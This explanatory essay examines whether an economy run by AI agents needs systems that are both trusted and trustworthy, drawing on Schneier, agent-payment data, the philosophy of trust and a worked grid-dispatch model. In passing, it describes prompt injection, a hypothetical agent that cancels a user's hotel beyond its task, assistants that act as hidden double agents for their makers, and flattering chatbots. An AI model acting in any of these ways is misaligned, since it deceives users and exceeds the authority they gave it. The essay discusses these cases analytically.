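# Trust and trustworthiness in an economy run by AI systems

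## What the claim says and where it comes from

In *AI Needs to Be Both Trusted and Trustworthy*, a short 2024 essay in Wired, the security technologist Bruce Schneier claimed that a world in which AI systems run everything would need both trust and trustworthiness at once. Trust is a party's decision to depend on someone or something, whether or not that person or thing deserves it. Trustworthiness makes that decision a good one. A trustworthy system and the people behind it do what others depend on them to do, in stated conditions and even under attack.

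Schneier begins with the classical definition of a robot as something that senses, thinks and acts. In his account, the internet already fitted this definition in 2016, because phones, cameras and thermostats sensed, drones and autonomous cars acted, and software worked out what to do. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, improved the thinking part in 2023. He expected people to begin connecting these models to sensors and actuators (the motors and switches through which software moves things) in 2024.

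AI systems would start with small tasks, such as summarising email, booking travel and arguing with customer service over refunds. A household thermostat would go further and negotiate with the power company for cheap hours to charge the car. On a larger scale, buildings would be nodes in a single network that generates and consumes power. A factory's AI would schedule the robots, order supplies, arrange shipping and manage its own finances through the banks, calling in people for repairs or for work too specialised for the robots. Cars would use sensors in the road as well as their own, and a system in the cloud would pilot them all so that they could brake together. The sensors, motors and processing would be in different places, and Schneier considers only the whole network to be a robot.

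He argues that if decentralised AIs "run everything" in this way, it matters a great deal who controls them. He compares this to an industry in which one agency employs all the lawyers and executive assistants. This leads him to the claim that an "AI that is both trusted and trustworthy will become a critical requirement."

Schneier's argument depends mostly on this comparison, which he does not spell out. A company that hires a lawyer expects the lawyer to serve the company. Suppose that its lawyer and those of its rival, supplier and bank all take orders from the same agency. The agency could read every side's secrets and favour one client over another, and a bad instruction from its head office would reach every client on the same day. Each client would see only a diligent lawyer and have little reason to suspect anything.

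Schneier's claim is conditional, and he wrote that the rethinking of governance and economy the condition called for was "not going to happen soon". He does not define his two key words in the essay, but in *AI and Trust*, a talk he gave at Harvard in September 2023, he had already distinguished the trust between people who know each other from the "social trust" that people place in strangers and services. He had also called on governments to regulate whoever controls AI.

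### Agents, principals and controllers

An AI agent is an AI system that plans, acts through tools and reacts to the results, with limited human direction. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, describes the usual construction as a language model joined to an ordinary program that keeps the model running and on task. Muse, a personal assistant from Meta, is such an agent. Assistants of this kind look for deals and, once a user has provided banking details, make the purchase (Marketplace, *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works*, 2026).

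The shopper is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. Meta is the controller, the party that builds or runs the system or can change it. A firm that builds an AI to run its own factory is both. With a consumer assistant, the principal and the controller are different parties, and their interests may differ. The shopper gives the orders, but Meta decides how the assistant works for every user at once. In Schneier's comparison, the clients are the principals and the agency is the controller.

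Delegation means handing over a task together with the authority to carry it out, and that authority can be narrow. According to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200. A shopper who picks the $50 cap lets the agent choose a toaster but probably not a television.

A critical function is a task whose failure causes large, widespread or irreversible harm, such as running a power grid or settling payments between banks. Scale can turn an ordinary task into a critical one. An error in one home's thermostat leaves one family cold, but if one piece of software manages demand for every building in a city, as it might in Schneier's power network, the same error could switch thousands of heaters at once, and the grid would have to absorb the sudden change in demand.

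### Two meanings of "decentralised"

Schneier calls his AIs decentralised but describes the system that drives the cars as centralised. Both descriptions can be true because "decentralised" covers two quite different arrangements. In the fleet, the cars are spread over a continent, but one centre makes the decisions. The centre's operator can redirect every car, and so can a government with power over the operator or an intruder who gets into its servers. A passenger cannot tell who controls the centre by inspecting the car, because the decisions are made elsewhere.

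In an open market of agents, by contrast, nobody is in charge. Xu (2026) proposes a fairly pure version of such a market in *The Agent Economy*. Agents would hold their own digital wallets and issue their own identities, and anyone who can generate a pair of cryptographic keys could put an agent on the market without permission from a bank, a company or a state. Such a market needs some way to vouch for strangers. The law and the fear of a bad reputation do much to keep human strangers honest, but Xu points out that a court cannot usefully fine or imprison an agent and that nobody can shame it into keeping its word.

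Xu proposes doing without trust between the agents. An agent that hires another would put the payment in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) that releases the money when it receives cryptographic proof that the work is complete. The parties then need to trust only the program and the ledger. This works where a machine can check the work, as with a defined computation. It helps much less with a legal opinion or a hotel room, where somebody has to judge whether the client got what was promised. The parties must also still trust the people who wrote the program to have written it correctly.

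Some cases fall between the two arrangements. Schneier compares his network of buildings to an ant colony or a human army, but only the army has a commander. Tomašev and colleagues observe that there may be no single party who can see the state of a whole multi-agent system, because many different people and organisations control the participants. A network of buildings controlled that way would resemble the colony, while one in which a grid company ran every building's AI itself would be much more like the army.

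Muse raises both problems. It passed 10 million active users in November 2026, according to Enter.co's *Compras con agentes de IA* (2026). It therefore has millions of principals and one controller, which is close to Schneier's agency. To a shop, though, each copy of Muse is an unknown agent spending someone else's money. Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents* reports that companies have responded in different ways. Amazon shut Muse out of its store, though it is reportedly reconsidering, and United Airlines forbids outside assistants to book its flights. Walmart plans to admit Muse on its own conditions. Target has changed its terms so that anything an agent buys counts as authorised by the shopper. An executive at Cloudflare, a company that helps websites screen their traffic, told Digiday that the shops all want to know who is visiting their sites and why.

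### How much of this economy exists

By the end of 2026, few consumers bought through AI agents, although they could do so fairly easily. The season from Black Friday to Christmas was the first in which assistants able to complete a purchase were widely available, but an analyst told Marketplace that most shoppers used AI to find products and then pressed "buy" themselves. Enter.co, citing The New York Times, reports that agents placed about $20 million in orders through Link, the digital wallet of the payments company Stripe, between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe had processed $40 billion in total over the same days of 2025. Inc. Russia (2026) cites Uber's figure that about 500 of some 320 million rides and orders in the last week of October came through agents.

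Growth from this base is fast. Inc. Russia also reports that daily agent spending through Link rose almost 80-fold between early September and mid-November, though the service had only just started, so almost any success would have produced a large multiple. iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that agents account for 0.4% of online shopping transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value. It also cites a survey figure from the card company Visa that only 23% of American adults trusted generative AI to make payments for them. This wariness seems to have some basis, since the same article reports that when Visa had 22 agents make 15 purchases each, only 57% of the purchases ended in a product that suited the user's needs.

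Agents also buy from machines, in many tiny transactions. An agent in the middle of a task may need to buy fresh data, or an answer from a more capable model, for a cent or less. Card networks cannot serve this trade because fixed fees would take up most of such small payments. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives the example of a $0.31 payment with a fixed card fee of $0.30.

Several companies have published payment protocols to fill the gap. The most widely used is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a status code that the web's designers reserved long ago but hardly anyone used. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes the exchange in three steps: the agent requests a resource, the server replies with code 402 and its terms, and the agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. An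 intermediary called a facilitator then checks the payment, which is made in a stablecoin (a digital token pegged to the dollar), and records it on a blockchain. A person is involved only at the start, when a developer puts money in the agent's wallet.

The payment totals look enormous. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a count by the analytics firm Chainalysis of x402 payments made by agents and other software on Base, the blockchain that Coinbase incubated. The total rose from about 1,500 by the middle of 2025 to more than 138 million a little over a year later. More than 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents.

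But a count of payments is a poor measure of trade. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments made on Base from September 2025 to June 2026, worth $44.1 million in all. Sham payments can look genuine, since real agents also pay small fixed sums at machine speed, so the researchers traced which wallets shared a source of funds and checked whether the money ever left the group. In 21% of the payments, a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within a cluster of linked wallets. Some of those clusters may be honest, because a company that keeps wallets for its customers' agents produces the same pattern, but their payments are not evidence of independent buyers. The researchers put the value of genuine trade between about $188,000 and $20.3 million. The lower figure counts only money shown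 to have reached a service they could name. Facilitators pay the blockchain's fees, so inflating the count costs the wallets' owners almost nothing. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing the whole record would take about $356,000 in fees.

In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) asked how much of the trade came from agents rather than ordinary scheduled scripts, which leave the same trace. He excluded self-payments and other suspicious flows on three blockchains, which left $25.6 million, and between 0.6% and 7.5% of that looked like the work of agents. He concedes that these figures may be too low, because his tests count an agent that repeatedly pays one service as a script. Even so, both studies indicate that the trade is far smaller than the headline count suggests.

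Hodge also found that nothing in x402 establishes who is responsible for a payment, a less noticed finding that matters more to Schneier's question than the totals do. Owners can claim their agents in public registries, but registration is voluntary and most participants skip it. Ling and colleagues met the same obstacle when they studied payments. What they call an operator may control thousands of wallets that look like separate buyers and sellers, but the payment record doesn't identify the operator, so they had to infer these connections from the movement of funds. A market that looks from outside as if it is full of strangers may therefore be a few controllers trading with themselves.

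### A proposal to design the market first

Tomašev and colleagues wrote *Virtual Agent Economies* before most trade between AI agents existed, and they wanted its rules settled in advance. They call a set of linked markets in which agents deal with one another a "sandbox economy", and they classify such economies by two properties. The first is origin, meaning whether somebody designs the economy or it emerges as people adopt agents. The second is permeability, meaning how much the agent economy and the human economy outside it can affect each other. They expect a vast and highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident if nobody intervenes.

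They worry that trouble could spread quickly from one AI agent to another. In the "flash crash" of 2010, on the usual explanation, automated traders reacted to one another faster than any person could step in, and share prices suddenly collapsed. They think agents that negotiate over everything from electricity to hotel rooms could do something similar in markets that have never moved that fast. They also expect unfairness, because the more capable assistant tends to get its user the better deal.

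Tomašev and colleagues discuss remedies that include credentials that let an agent prove facts about itself, trials in a sealed environment for agents in high-risk sectors, and a separate currency for agents, with supervised exchange for ordinary money. If every user's agent received the same amount of that currency, richer users could not simply outbid the rest, although a more capable agent might still spend its share better. They accept that a perfectly sealed economy would be useless, since agents have to buy things that people want. They also concede that no single actor decides how permeable the economy is. Its permeability results from what everyone does, so insulating it requires competitors to agree.

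There is little sign of such an agreement so far. Hodge found that 99.6% of the value moving through x402 was in one dollar-pegged token, USDC, and the foundation that now looks after the protocol counts Visa and Mastercard among its members. Agents are spending the same dollars as everyone else, through many of the same companies. For now, the small size of the trade does more than any designed barrier to keep its failures from spreading.

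## The difference between trusting an AI and its being trustworthy

Trust is an attitude of the person who depends on something, while trustworthiness is a quality of the thing they depend on. A patient who lets an AI system read her scan trusts it, but losing that trust would not change the system's ability to find a tumour. An engineer can improve that ability but cannot directly control how much the patient trusts the system. Everett, Claessens and colleagues point out in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of psychological research, that people form their own impressions of a system, often from very little information.

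Official definitions do not always distinguish trust from trustworthiness. The glossary of NIST, the US government's standards agency, gives one definition of "trust" as a belief about an entity and another as a characteristic of the entity. A company that advertises "trusted AI" could use either definition, so it could claim success when customers trust its product more, even if the product works no better than before.

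Everett and colleagues also divide the customer's trust into steps. In the model that most psychologists use, a person judges how trustworthy a system seems, forms an attitude of trust, and then acts on it. But people's actions don't always match the trust they report. In some studies, people said that they trusted an AI system but did not use it, perhaps because new technology made them anxious or the risk seemed high. In one cross-cultural study, not yet peer-reviewed, people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but changed their judgements about as much on the advice of either. A survey of attitudes alone would not have shown how much the AI influenced them.

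### Trustworthy for whom, and for what

A full statement of an AI system's trustworthiness specifies who is relying on it, for what task, and in what conditions. Calling the system "trustworthy" without these details leaves out most of what a person needs to know.

Suppose a small firm uses one AI agent both to fix its website's code and to draft the lease for its new office. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), describes such agents' abilities as "jagged", or strong in some fields and weak in others. They are strongest in software, where a computer can check the result and mistakes show up quickly. Law is among the fields where they struggle most, because only a qualified lawyer can say whether a document is sound. The firm could therefore be right to depend on the agent for the website but wrong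 to depend on it for the lease.

An AI's trustworthiness depends on the conditions as much as the task. Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, which is success under given conditions, from reliability, which is success time after time. They note that a small change in the wording of a request can cause a language model to make mistakes. Reliability is even harder to achieve in a hostile setting. An agent that repairs code well when following the firm's own instructions may fail when it reads messages from strangers, who can hide commands that the model may obey. Security engineers call this attack prompt injection.

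It is easy to forget that a system can be trustworthy for some people and not for others. A self-driving car that always protects its passengers is trustworthy for them but perhaps not for someone crossing the road. Everett and colleagues report that people trust a car that would protect them as passengers more than one that would protect pedestrians. In a market, an agent that bargains hard and keeps its user's secrets may be what the user wants but harmful to the people who have to deal with it.

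Some official definitions tie trustworthiness to a particular task or function. One NIST definition describes it as being worthy of trust to fulfil whatever critical requirements a particular system or function may have, and another refers to "specific tasks". Public trust in AI also varies with how it is used. Almost half of the 48,340 people in a global survey cited by Everett and colleagues were willing to trust AI overall, but they trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI or AI for managing staff.

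The philosopher Annette Baier proposed in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that one person trusts another with something the first person values. The trusted person usually has some discretion, within limits, over how to look after it. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because she thinks it would look better has been untrustworthy, however kindly she meant it. Similarly, if a user asks an AI agent to find a cheaper flight and it also cancels her hotel to save her money, it has gone beyond what she entrusted to it, even if the saving is real.

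### Three uses of "trusted"

In everyday speech, people who call an app trusted mean they believe it will work. But "trusted" can also mean that people have put something in its power, which they may do without believing in it. Baier gives the example of a local shop where somebody has poisoned food on the shelves. Its customers may keep relying on the shop after they stop trusting it, because they have nowhere else to buy food. Schneier makes the same point about the local police, the only police in town, and expects people to have to rely on AI in the same way. An applicant whose bank lets an AI system decide on loans has entrusted her application to that system, whatever she thinks of it.

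People's use of an AI system is poor evidence that they believe it is trustworthy. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, describes a study in which people became more willing to share personal information when they had a strategic reason to or could compare themselves with their peers. They may have been responding to competition without having any particular confidence in whoever collected the data.

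Security engineers use the word "trust" in a third way. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a reference for people who write internet standards, defines a "trusted process" as a component whose privileges would let it violate the system's security policy if it ran incorrectly or maliciously. In this sense, calling a component "trusted" is a warning that it can do damage, and a careful designer tries to have as few such components as possible.

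An AI agent that holds the password to a company's bank account is trusted in this sense from its first day, before anyone knows whether it is any good. Taking the password away makes the agent less trusted and the company safer. A spending cap like Walmart's works the same way. It is good for a new agent of unknown quality to be an "untrusted process" under one of Shirey's definitions, meaning a component that cannot affect security even if it misbehaves, for instance because the core of the operating system confines it.

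The engineers are not entirely consistent either. The same glossary defines a "trusted system" as one that does what its design requires, and nothing else, despite accidents, mistakes and attacks, which is close to what most people would call trustworthy. Shirey reserves the term "trustworthy system" for one that people trust and that also warrants their trust, because somebody can validate its behaviour convincingly, such as by formal analysis (mathematical proof about what a program will do) or by reading its code.

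This definition makes evidence of trustworthiness part of trustworthiness itself. In the ordinary sense, a system could be trustworthy even if nobody could show it, just as a stranger can be honest before anyone has checked. Schneier leans towards the stricter sense when he asks for AI whose behaviour, limitations and training people understand. Large language models do badly by that standard, because their behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that no reviewer can read like ordinary code. Treating trustworthiness and the evidence for it as separate things is clearer, but anyone deciding whether to deal with an unknown agent can act only on the evidence.

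### The four combinations

If trust and trustworthiness are separate, a system can have both, only one, or neither. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who observed that being trustworthy is neither necessary nor sufficient for gaining trust. Deceivers win trust they do not deserve, and honest people sometimes fail to win it.

Modern chess programs are both trusted and trustworthy. Players use them to prepare for tournaments, and the programs deserve that trust when it comes to finding strong moves. Ryan notes that chess programs were not yet good enough in the early 1990s.

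An aid is trusted but not trustworthy when people rely on it and make mistakes as a result. Everett and colleagues describe an experiment with simulated flight tasks in which people who received automated recommendations made more mistakes than people who received none. Some took actions they should not have, and others failed to act when they should have. The aid may not have been bad on average, but it was not good enough for people to stop checking for themselves, and they seem to have checked less.

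A system can also be trustworthy but not trusted. A common example is algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Irlenbusch traces the idea to a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues. A program that forecasts demand better than a shop's manager will still be wrong on some days, and the manager may stop using it after the first mistake. Everett and colleagues add that trust falls especially fast when the algorithm fails at something that looks easy.

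Visa's survey and trial purchases suggest that shopping agents were often neither trusted nor trustworthy at the end of 2026, at least for buying without supervision.

Refusing to use a trustworthy system is not always a mistake. Irlenbusch points out that people can resist on principle, as when they think a decision about them should rest with a human. A student might accept that an AI grades essays as accurately as her teacher and still want the teacher to read hers. Better evidence of accuracy would not, and should not, change her mind.

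### Friends, services and double agents

The trust that matters for Schneier's claim is mostly trust between strangers. In a 2025 version of his talk, Schneier distinguishes interpersonal trust from social trust with the example of sending a package across town. Someone who asks a friend to take it is using interpersonal trust, which rests on what she knows of the friend's character. Someone who uses the post office knows nothing about the people who will carry the package, but can still predict that it will arrive. Schneier calls this social trust, and it consists of reliability and predictability. Both kinds of trust can get the package delivered, but only social trust can scale to a global delivery service.

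Interpersonal and social trust both rely on mechanisms that induce people to behave well. Schneier counts four, which he first set out in his 2012 book *Liars and Outliers*: morals, concern for reputation, laws, and security technologies that limit what people can do. Morals and reputation support interpersonal trust because they work from person to person, while laws and security technologies support social trust because they work on people who have never met.

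The division is not strict, because reputation can evidently support social trust too, provided that somebody keeps the record and people cannot easily fake it. Schneier's own example of social trust is Uber, which he says made a dangerous trade much safer because the app monitors both driver and passenger and both compete for star ratings. A star rating is a reputation, and it works between strangers because a company collects and displays it.

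The list looks different for AI systems. A model may have learned something about morals, but it has no upbringing or conscience that a stranger can count on, and, as Xu argued, nobody can shame it. Security technology can directly limit what the software can reach, but the law has to act on the people behind it, which is why Schneier wants regulation aimed at them.

Schneier also thinks people confuse the two kinds of trust. They treat companies as friends when companies are services, and in his view a corporation is "precisely as immoral" as it can get away with being. Many online services seem to act for their users but also work secretly for their owners. He calls these services double agents because people trust them even though they are not trustworthy. When a chatbot recommends a hotel, the user cannot tell from the answer whether it found the best deal or its maker took a payment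 from the hotel.

Schneier expects AI to make this worse because people will think of these systems as human when they talk to them in ordinary language, will tell a personal assistant far more than they tell a search engine, and will often have no alternative. Evidence supports at least part of his worry. Everett and colleagues cite a study, again not yet peer-reviewed, in which people judged flattering AI tools to be more intelligent and more moral.

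Serving two parties becomes harmful when the conflict of interest is hidden. An estate agent paid by the seller can still be useful to a buyer who knows about the arrangement, and an assistant that disclosed its commissions would be in much the same position. A double agent, however, may be highly trustworthy for its controller, who gets the steering it paid for, while the user takes that same good performance as a sign of loyalty.

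### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Psychologists usually divide trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity, following a model of trust within organisations that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman published in 1995. According to Irlenbusch, they understood trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions without being able to fully monitor or control that party. The three components are reasons to accept that vulnerability. They were meant for people, and each needs some adaptation before it can be applied to software.

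Ability translates most easily. The system can do the task, and do it often enough for the purpose.

In a person, benevolence means wishing the other party well. Even if software has no wishes, users can still apply the useful part of this idea by asking whose interests it serves. They can ask what its makers trained it to achieve, who pays for it, and whether it would recommend the cheaper product when the more expensive one earned its controller a commission. Users can answer some of these questions about design and business from documents.

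Integrity means holding to principles that the other party accepts. For an AI system that handles refunds, it could mean applying the published policy the same way to every customer, including those who would never notice a breach. It could also mean behaving the same way whether or not anyone is testing the system.

In computer security, however, "integrity" means that data, code and computation are correct and complete, and that nobody has improperly altered them. Schneier's everyday examples include the undo button, which reverses an accidental change, and the reboot, which returns a computer to a known good state. Small stickers on a road sign that fool a self-driving car are an attack on integrity because they corrupt the car's input.

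A system can have either kind of integrity without the other. A refund system that cheats customers as its owner designed it to has intact code and data but no moral integrity. Another may have had good principles until a criminal broke in and changed them.

The 1995 list has no obvious place for that second failure. An employee who takes a bribe lacks integrity, but software does not show a flaw of character when an intruder alters it. Any account of trustworthy AI therefore has to add resistance to attack. Schneier considers it indispensable, and claims that people will not trust even an accurate AI without a guarantee that it has not been hacked. Later in the same talk, he predicts that people will use and trust such systems even though they are not trustworthy. The second prediction fits the evidence on over-trust better, while the first is more plausible as a rule for careful institutions.

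Everett and colleagues find that both performance and perceived morality affect how much people trust an AI, and that which matters more depends on the system. In one study of 20 systems, also not yet peer-reviewed, performance was the stronger indicator of trust in Google Maps, and perceived morality was the stronger indicator for autonomous killer drones. They warn that one quality does not guarantee the other, since a system can be highly capable but deceptive, or designed with good intentions but unreliable.

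### Whether anyone can trust an AI at all

Some philosophers think all talk of trusting AI is a mistake. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, it is widely accepted that trust is more than reliance. People rely on a chair not to collapse, but most philosophers of trust would deny that this is trust.

For Baier, trust differs from mere reliance because it means depending on someone's good will and accepting the risk that it may not last. The philosopher Immanuel Kant's neighbours are said to have told the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because they had relied on his habits and not on any concern for them.

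Ryan applies this distinction to AI. He argues that a person who trusts someone to do something is confident that they will do it, believes they are competent to do it, and is vulnerable if they do not. He accepts that all three conditions can hold when the trusted party is an AI system. But he thinks genuine trust also requires that the person trusting could be betrayed, and that the trusted party acts out of good will or a commitment for which others can hold them responsible.

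AI fails these further conditions, according to Ryan. It feels nothing when somebody counts on it, so it cannot act out of good will. People also cannot sensibly blame it. Ryan discusses a story in which the philosopher Herman Tavani imagines a robot chauffeur that refuses to run a red light when Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital. Tavani feels let down, but he admits that it would be unfair to call this betrayal, because the robot's program left it no choice. Without good will or blame, people can only predict what an AI will do from its past behaviour. Some theorists call that "rational" trust, but Ryan argues that it is only reliance.

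Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks. Today's agents are much more general, but that does not refute his argument, which depends on feeling and responsibility rather than on how many things a system can do. He assumes that no AI system has feelings, so the argument would be weakened if one turned out to have them.

One reply is that people do trust AI, whatever philosophers say. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This shows how people think and talk, and gives psychologists good reason to keep studying the subject, but it does not show that people are right. Ryan's answer is that all such trust is misplaced.

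A better reply is that an economy runs mainly on social trust, which does not require good will. In an example Ryan borrows, a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal penalties. Ryan concludes that the women can rely on him but cannot trust him. For Schneier, though, this is social trust working as it should, because the law has made the employer behave predictably and his staff can do their jobs without knowing what he thinks of them. If the word "trust" is the obstacle, "reliance" can replace it with little loss of substance. Schneier's claim is then that AI systems in critical roles must be both relied on and reliable.

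The distinction does matter, however, because good will covers situations that nobody foresaw, while fear of punishment works only where somebody might find out. The employer who fears punishment may behave differently at a conference abroad. Software raises a similar worry, because tests and rules cover the cases that their authors thought of, and the software has no concern for the user to guide it in other cases. Anyone who relies on an AI therefore has more reason to spell out the conditions than someone who relies on a good friend.

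Trust may also belong with the people behind the machine. Ryan himself allows that someone who buys at auction on eBay relies on the website and its algorithms but trusts the company and its staff to prevent fraud. Schneier likewise concludes that trustworthy AI requires "trustworthy AI controllers". Ryan thinks trust in a company may rest on its commitment to its users, but Schneier regards any belief in a corporation's good will as the old mistake of confusing a service with a friend. He thinks people should expect a company to behave well when the law gives it reason to. Baier takes a middle position. She thinks a customer can rely on a shopkeeper's desire for profit and also trust him to want his customers unharmed.

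This reply works only where there is a controller to trust, such as the large company behind a consumer assistant. It is not much help with an anonymous agent on a payment network where, as Hodge found, nothing establishes who is responsible.

Ryan also fears that calling AI trustworthy will shift responsibility away from those who make and use it, and this practical worry holds up better than his point about the word. Everett and colleagues report some evidence of such a shift. People who had AI help in a simulated drone strike felt less responsible for their decisions than people who had none. Everett and colleagues also cite critics who warn that labeling AI "trustworthy" can let a company look responsible while it avoids any serious obligation. The danger is smaller if everyone who uses the word also says who is accountable when the system fails.

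### Warranted trust

A person can trust a trustworthy system for a bad reason. Suppose two patients use the same accurate medical chatbot. One trusts it because her hospital has tested it on thousands of cases like hers and publishes the results, and the other because it sounds like a kind doctor. If an update made the chatbot less accurate, the published results would get worse too and the first patient could lose confidence in it, but the second would not notice as long as it sounded the same.

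Jacovi and colleagues drew this distinction in 2021. In Irlenbusch's summary of their work, trust is warranted when the system's actual trustworthiness causes it. The second patient's trust has no such cause, so it is correct only by luck. Without that connection, people will misuse bad systems and neglect good ones.

A confident tone, a friendly name or a certification badge can raise people's trust in an AI system without making it more trustworthy. Even honest information may not help. Everett and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether people trust an AI more when they can see how it works. Irlenbusch argues that information is useful only if it lets people tell a reliable system from an unreliable one, or shows them when to challenge a result.

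Schneier's phrase "both trusted and trustworthy" does not quite capture this. Taken literally, it would describe an economy in which everyone trusted every AI blindly and all the systems happened to be good. The first bad system to enter that economy would endanger it, because nobody could tell that system from the rest.

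## Why delegating a critical function takes both

Schneier states his requirement but does not argue for it step by step. Anyone who wants to test it can set out the argument like this:

1. A society that delegates a critical function to an AI agent gives the agent the power to do serious harm.
2. If the agent is not trustworthy, it will sooner or later do that harm.
3. If the people who could use the agent do not trust it, they will leave it unused, or check its work at a cost that eats up the gain.
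4. A society that wants the gain from delegation therefore needs agents that are both trustworthy and trusted.

Delegating work also means handing over authority, which almost by definition includes the power to do harm. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero point out that tasks differ in whether anyone can undo a mistake. For example, a user can delete an agent's bad draft of an email but can't take it back once the agent has sent it.

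The harm comes "sooner or later" because agents repeat their tasks so often. An agent that makes a decision every five minutes and gets one in 1,000 wrong will make a mistake about twice a week. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm each mistake does.

The step about distrust assumes that people can check little for themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people could achieve few of their goals without trust, since their plans depend on more information than they can gather and verify on their own. That is true in general, but it does not show that distrusting a particular agent would cancel the whole gain from delegating to it, because some checks take little effort.

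The conclusion also depends on the town wanting the gain from delegation, since a town content with human operators needs neither trusted nor trustworthy AI agents.

### Dispatching power for a district

Suppose an electricity company is considering using an AI agent to dispatch power for a district. The agent would decide which generators and batteries run, and which large customers cut back, so that supply always matches demand. Human operators do this job now. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that a right decision by the agent saves $1,000 in fuel compared with human operation, and a wrong one causes a blackout that costs $999,000.

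If p is the share of decisions that the agent gets right, its average gain per decision in dollars is

1,000p − 999,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p − 999,000

This is zero when p is 0.999, so delegation pays only if the agent is right more than 99.9% of the time. An agent that is right 99.5% of the time would lose $4,000 a decision on average, because one blackout cancels the gain from 999 good decisions. If a wrong decision lost only $1,000, delegation would pay as long as the agent was right more than half the time.

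The company could also add a check. Suppose the check costs $100 a decision and catches 90% of the agent's errors before they do any harm, in which case the human operators' decision takes effect instead. Suppose too that it never rejects a right decision. Only a tenth of the errors now cause a blackout, so the average gain becomes

1,000p − 99,900(1 − p) − 100 = 100,900p − 100,000

and the threshold falls to about 99.1%.

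| Share of decisions the agent gets right | Average gain without the check | Average gain with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | −$9,000 | −$109 |
| 99.5% | −$4,000 | about $395 |
| 99.9% | $0 | about $799 |
| 99.99% | $900 | about $890 |

### How far checking can replace trust

If an agent is right 99.99% of the time, a company that refuses to use it forgoes $900 a decision, while a company that uses it with an unnecessary check gives up only about $10. Checking is therefore a cheap way to deal with doubt, and the company doesn't need to know how reliable the agent is to benefit. If the company thinks the agent is equally likely to be right 99.5% or 99.99% of the time, using the agent unchecked loses $1,550 a decision on average, while using it with the check gains about $643.

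This weakens the argument's claim about distrust. A wary company with a good, cheap check can keep most of the gain, and the check is worth paying for unless the agent errs less than about once in 9,000 decisions. But the company still needs a fairly trustworthy agent, because one that is right only 99% of the time loses money even with the check. It also needs some reason to believe its agent is above the threshold, and the number of trials needed to show such high accuracy is itself a problem.

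The result depends heavily on the price of the check. If an engineer had to check each decision by working it out again for $990, almost none of the gain from even the 99.99% agent would be left. Tomašev and colleagues expect something like this in critical domains, where rigorous monitoring may cost so much that it is cheaper to give the job to a person.

There may also be too many decisions for people to check. An agent that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so 1,000 agents, one per district, would make 288,000. If an engineer spent ten minutes on each, the company would need 6,000 engineers working eight-hour shifts. Reid and colleagues list this mismatch among the risks of using many agents, because the people nominally in charge can no longer examine what the agents do. The company would probably have to automate the check, perhaps with another AI.

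The company would then be relying on the checker. If the check caught only 40% of errors, the threshold would rise to about 99.85%, and an agent that was right 99.5% of the time would again lose money, about $2,100 a decision. A company that believed its check caught 90% would not expect this loss. A catch rate as low as 40% is quite possible if the checker and the agent tend to make the same mistakes.

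### When many agents fail together

Suppose each of 1,000 districts has its own agent, and each agent fails 1% of the time. An average of ten agents are then failing at any moment, whether or not the failures are related. If the failures are independent, the number stays at about ten and almost never goes above 25. If they all come from one common fault, no agents fail 99% of the time, and all 1,000 fail together the other 1%.

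A grid with enough spare capacity to cover 50 failed districts would easily survive independent failures but would collapse under a fault common to all the agents. If its owners would accept a collapse one time in 10,000, they could use agents that fail independently as they are, but with agents that share a fault, they would have to make that fault a hundred times rarer.

This is why shared control, as in Schneier's single agency of lawyers, calls for a higher standard. One bad update from the controller can reach every agent, even if the agents run on different models. An attacker who breaks into the controller's systems can also choose when the agents fail, and would wait for the coldest evening of the year. A random fault might well happen on a mild spring night instead.

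Separate controllers do not guarantee independent failures either, because their models may share weaknesses. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Among the 71 models on Helm, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among the 349 models on the leaderboard run by the AI platform Hugging Face, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute quote the 60% as a result for over 350 models, but it comes from the 71 on Helm.

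Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, were more likely to make the same errors. More accurate models made fewer errors, but those errors were more likely to match, even when the models' companies and architectures differed. In an extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

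Models can share more errors than random choice would produce because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by estimating how strongly each question drew other models to the same mistake. Across 38 models and ten sets of questions, they still found modestly more shared errors than expected by chance.

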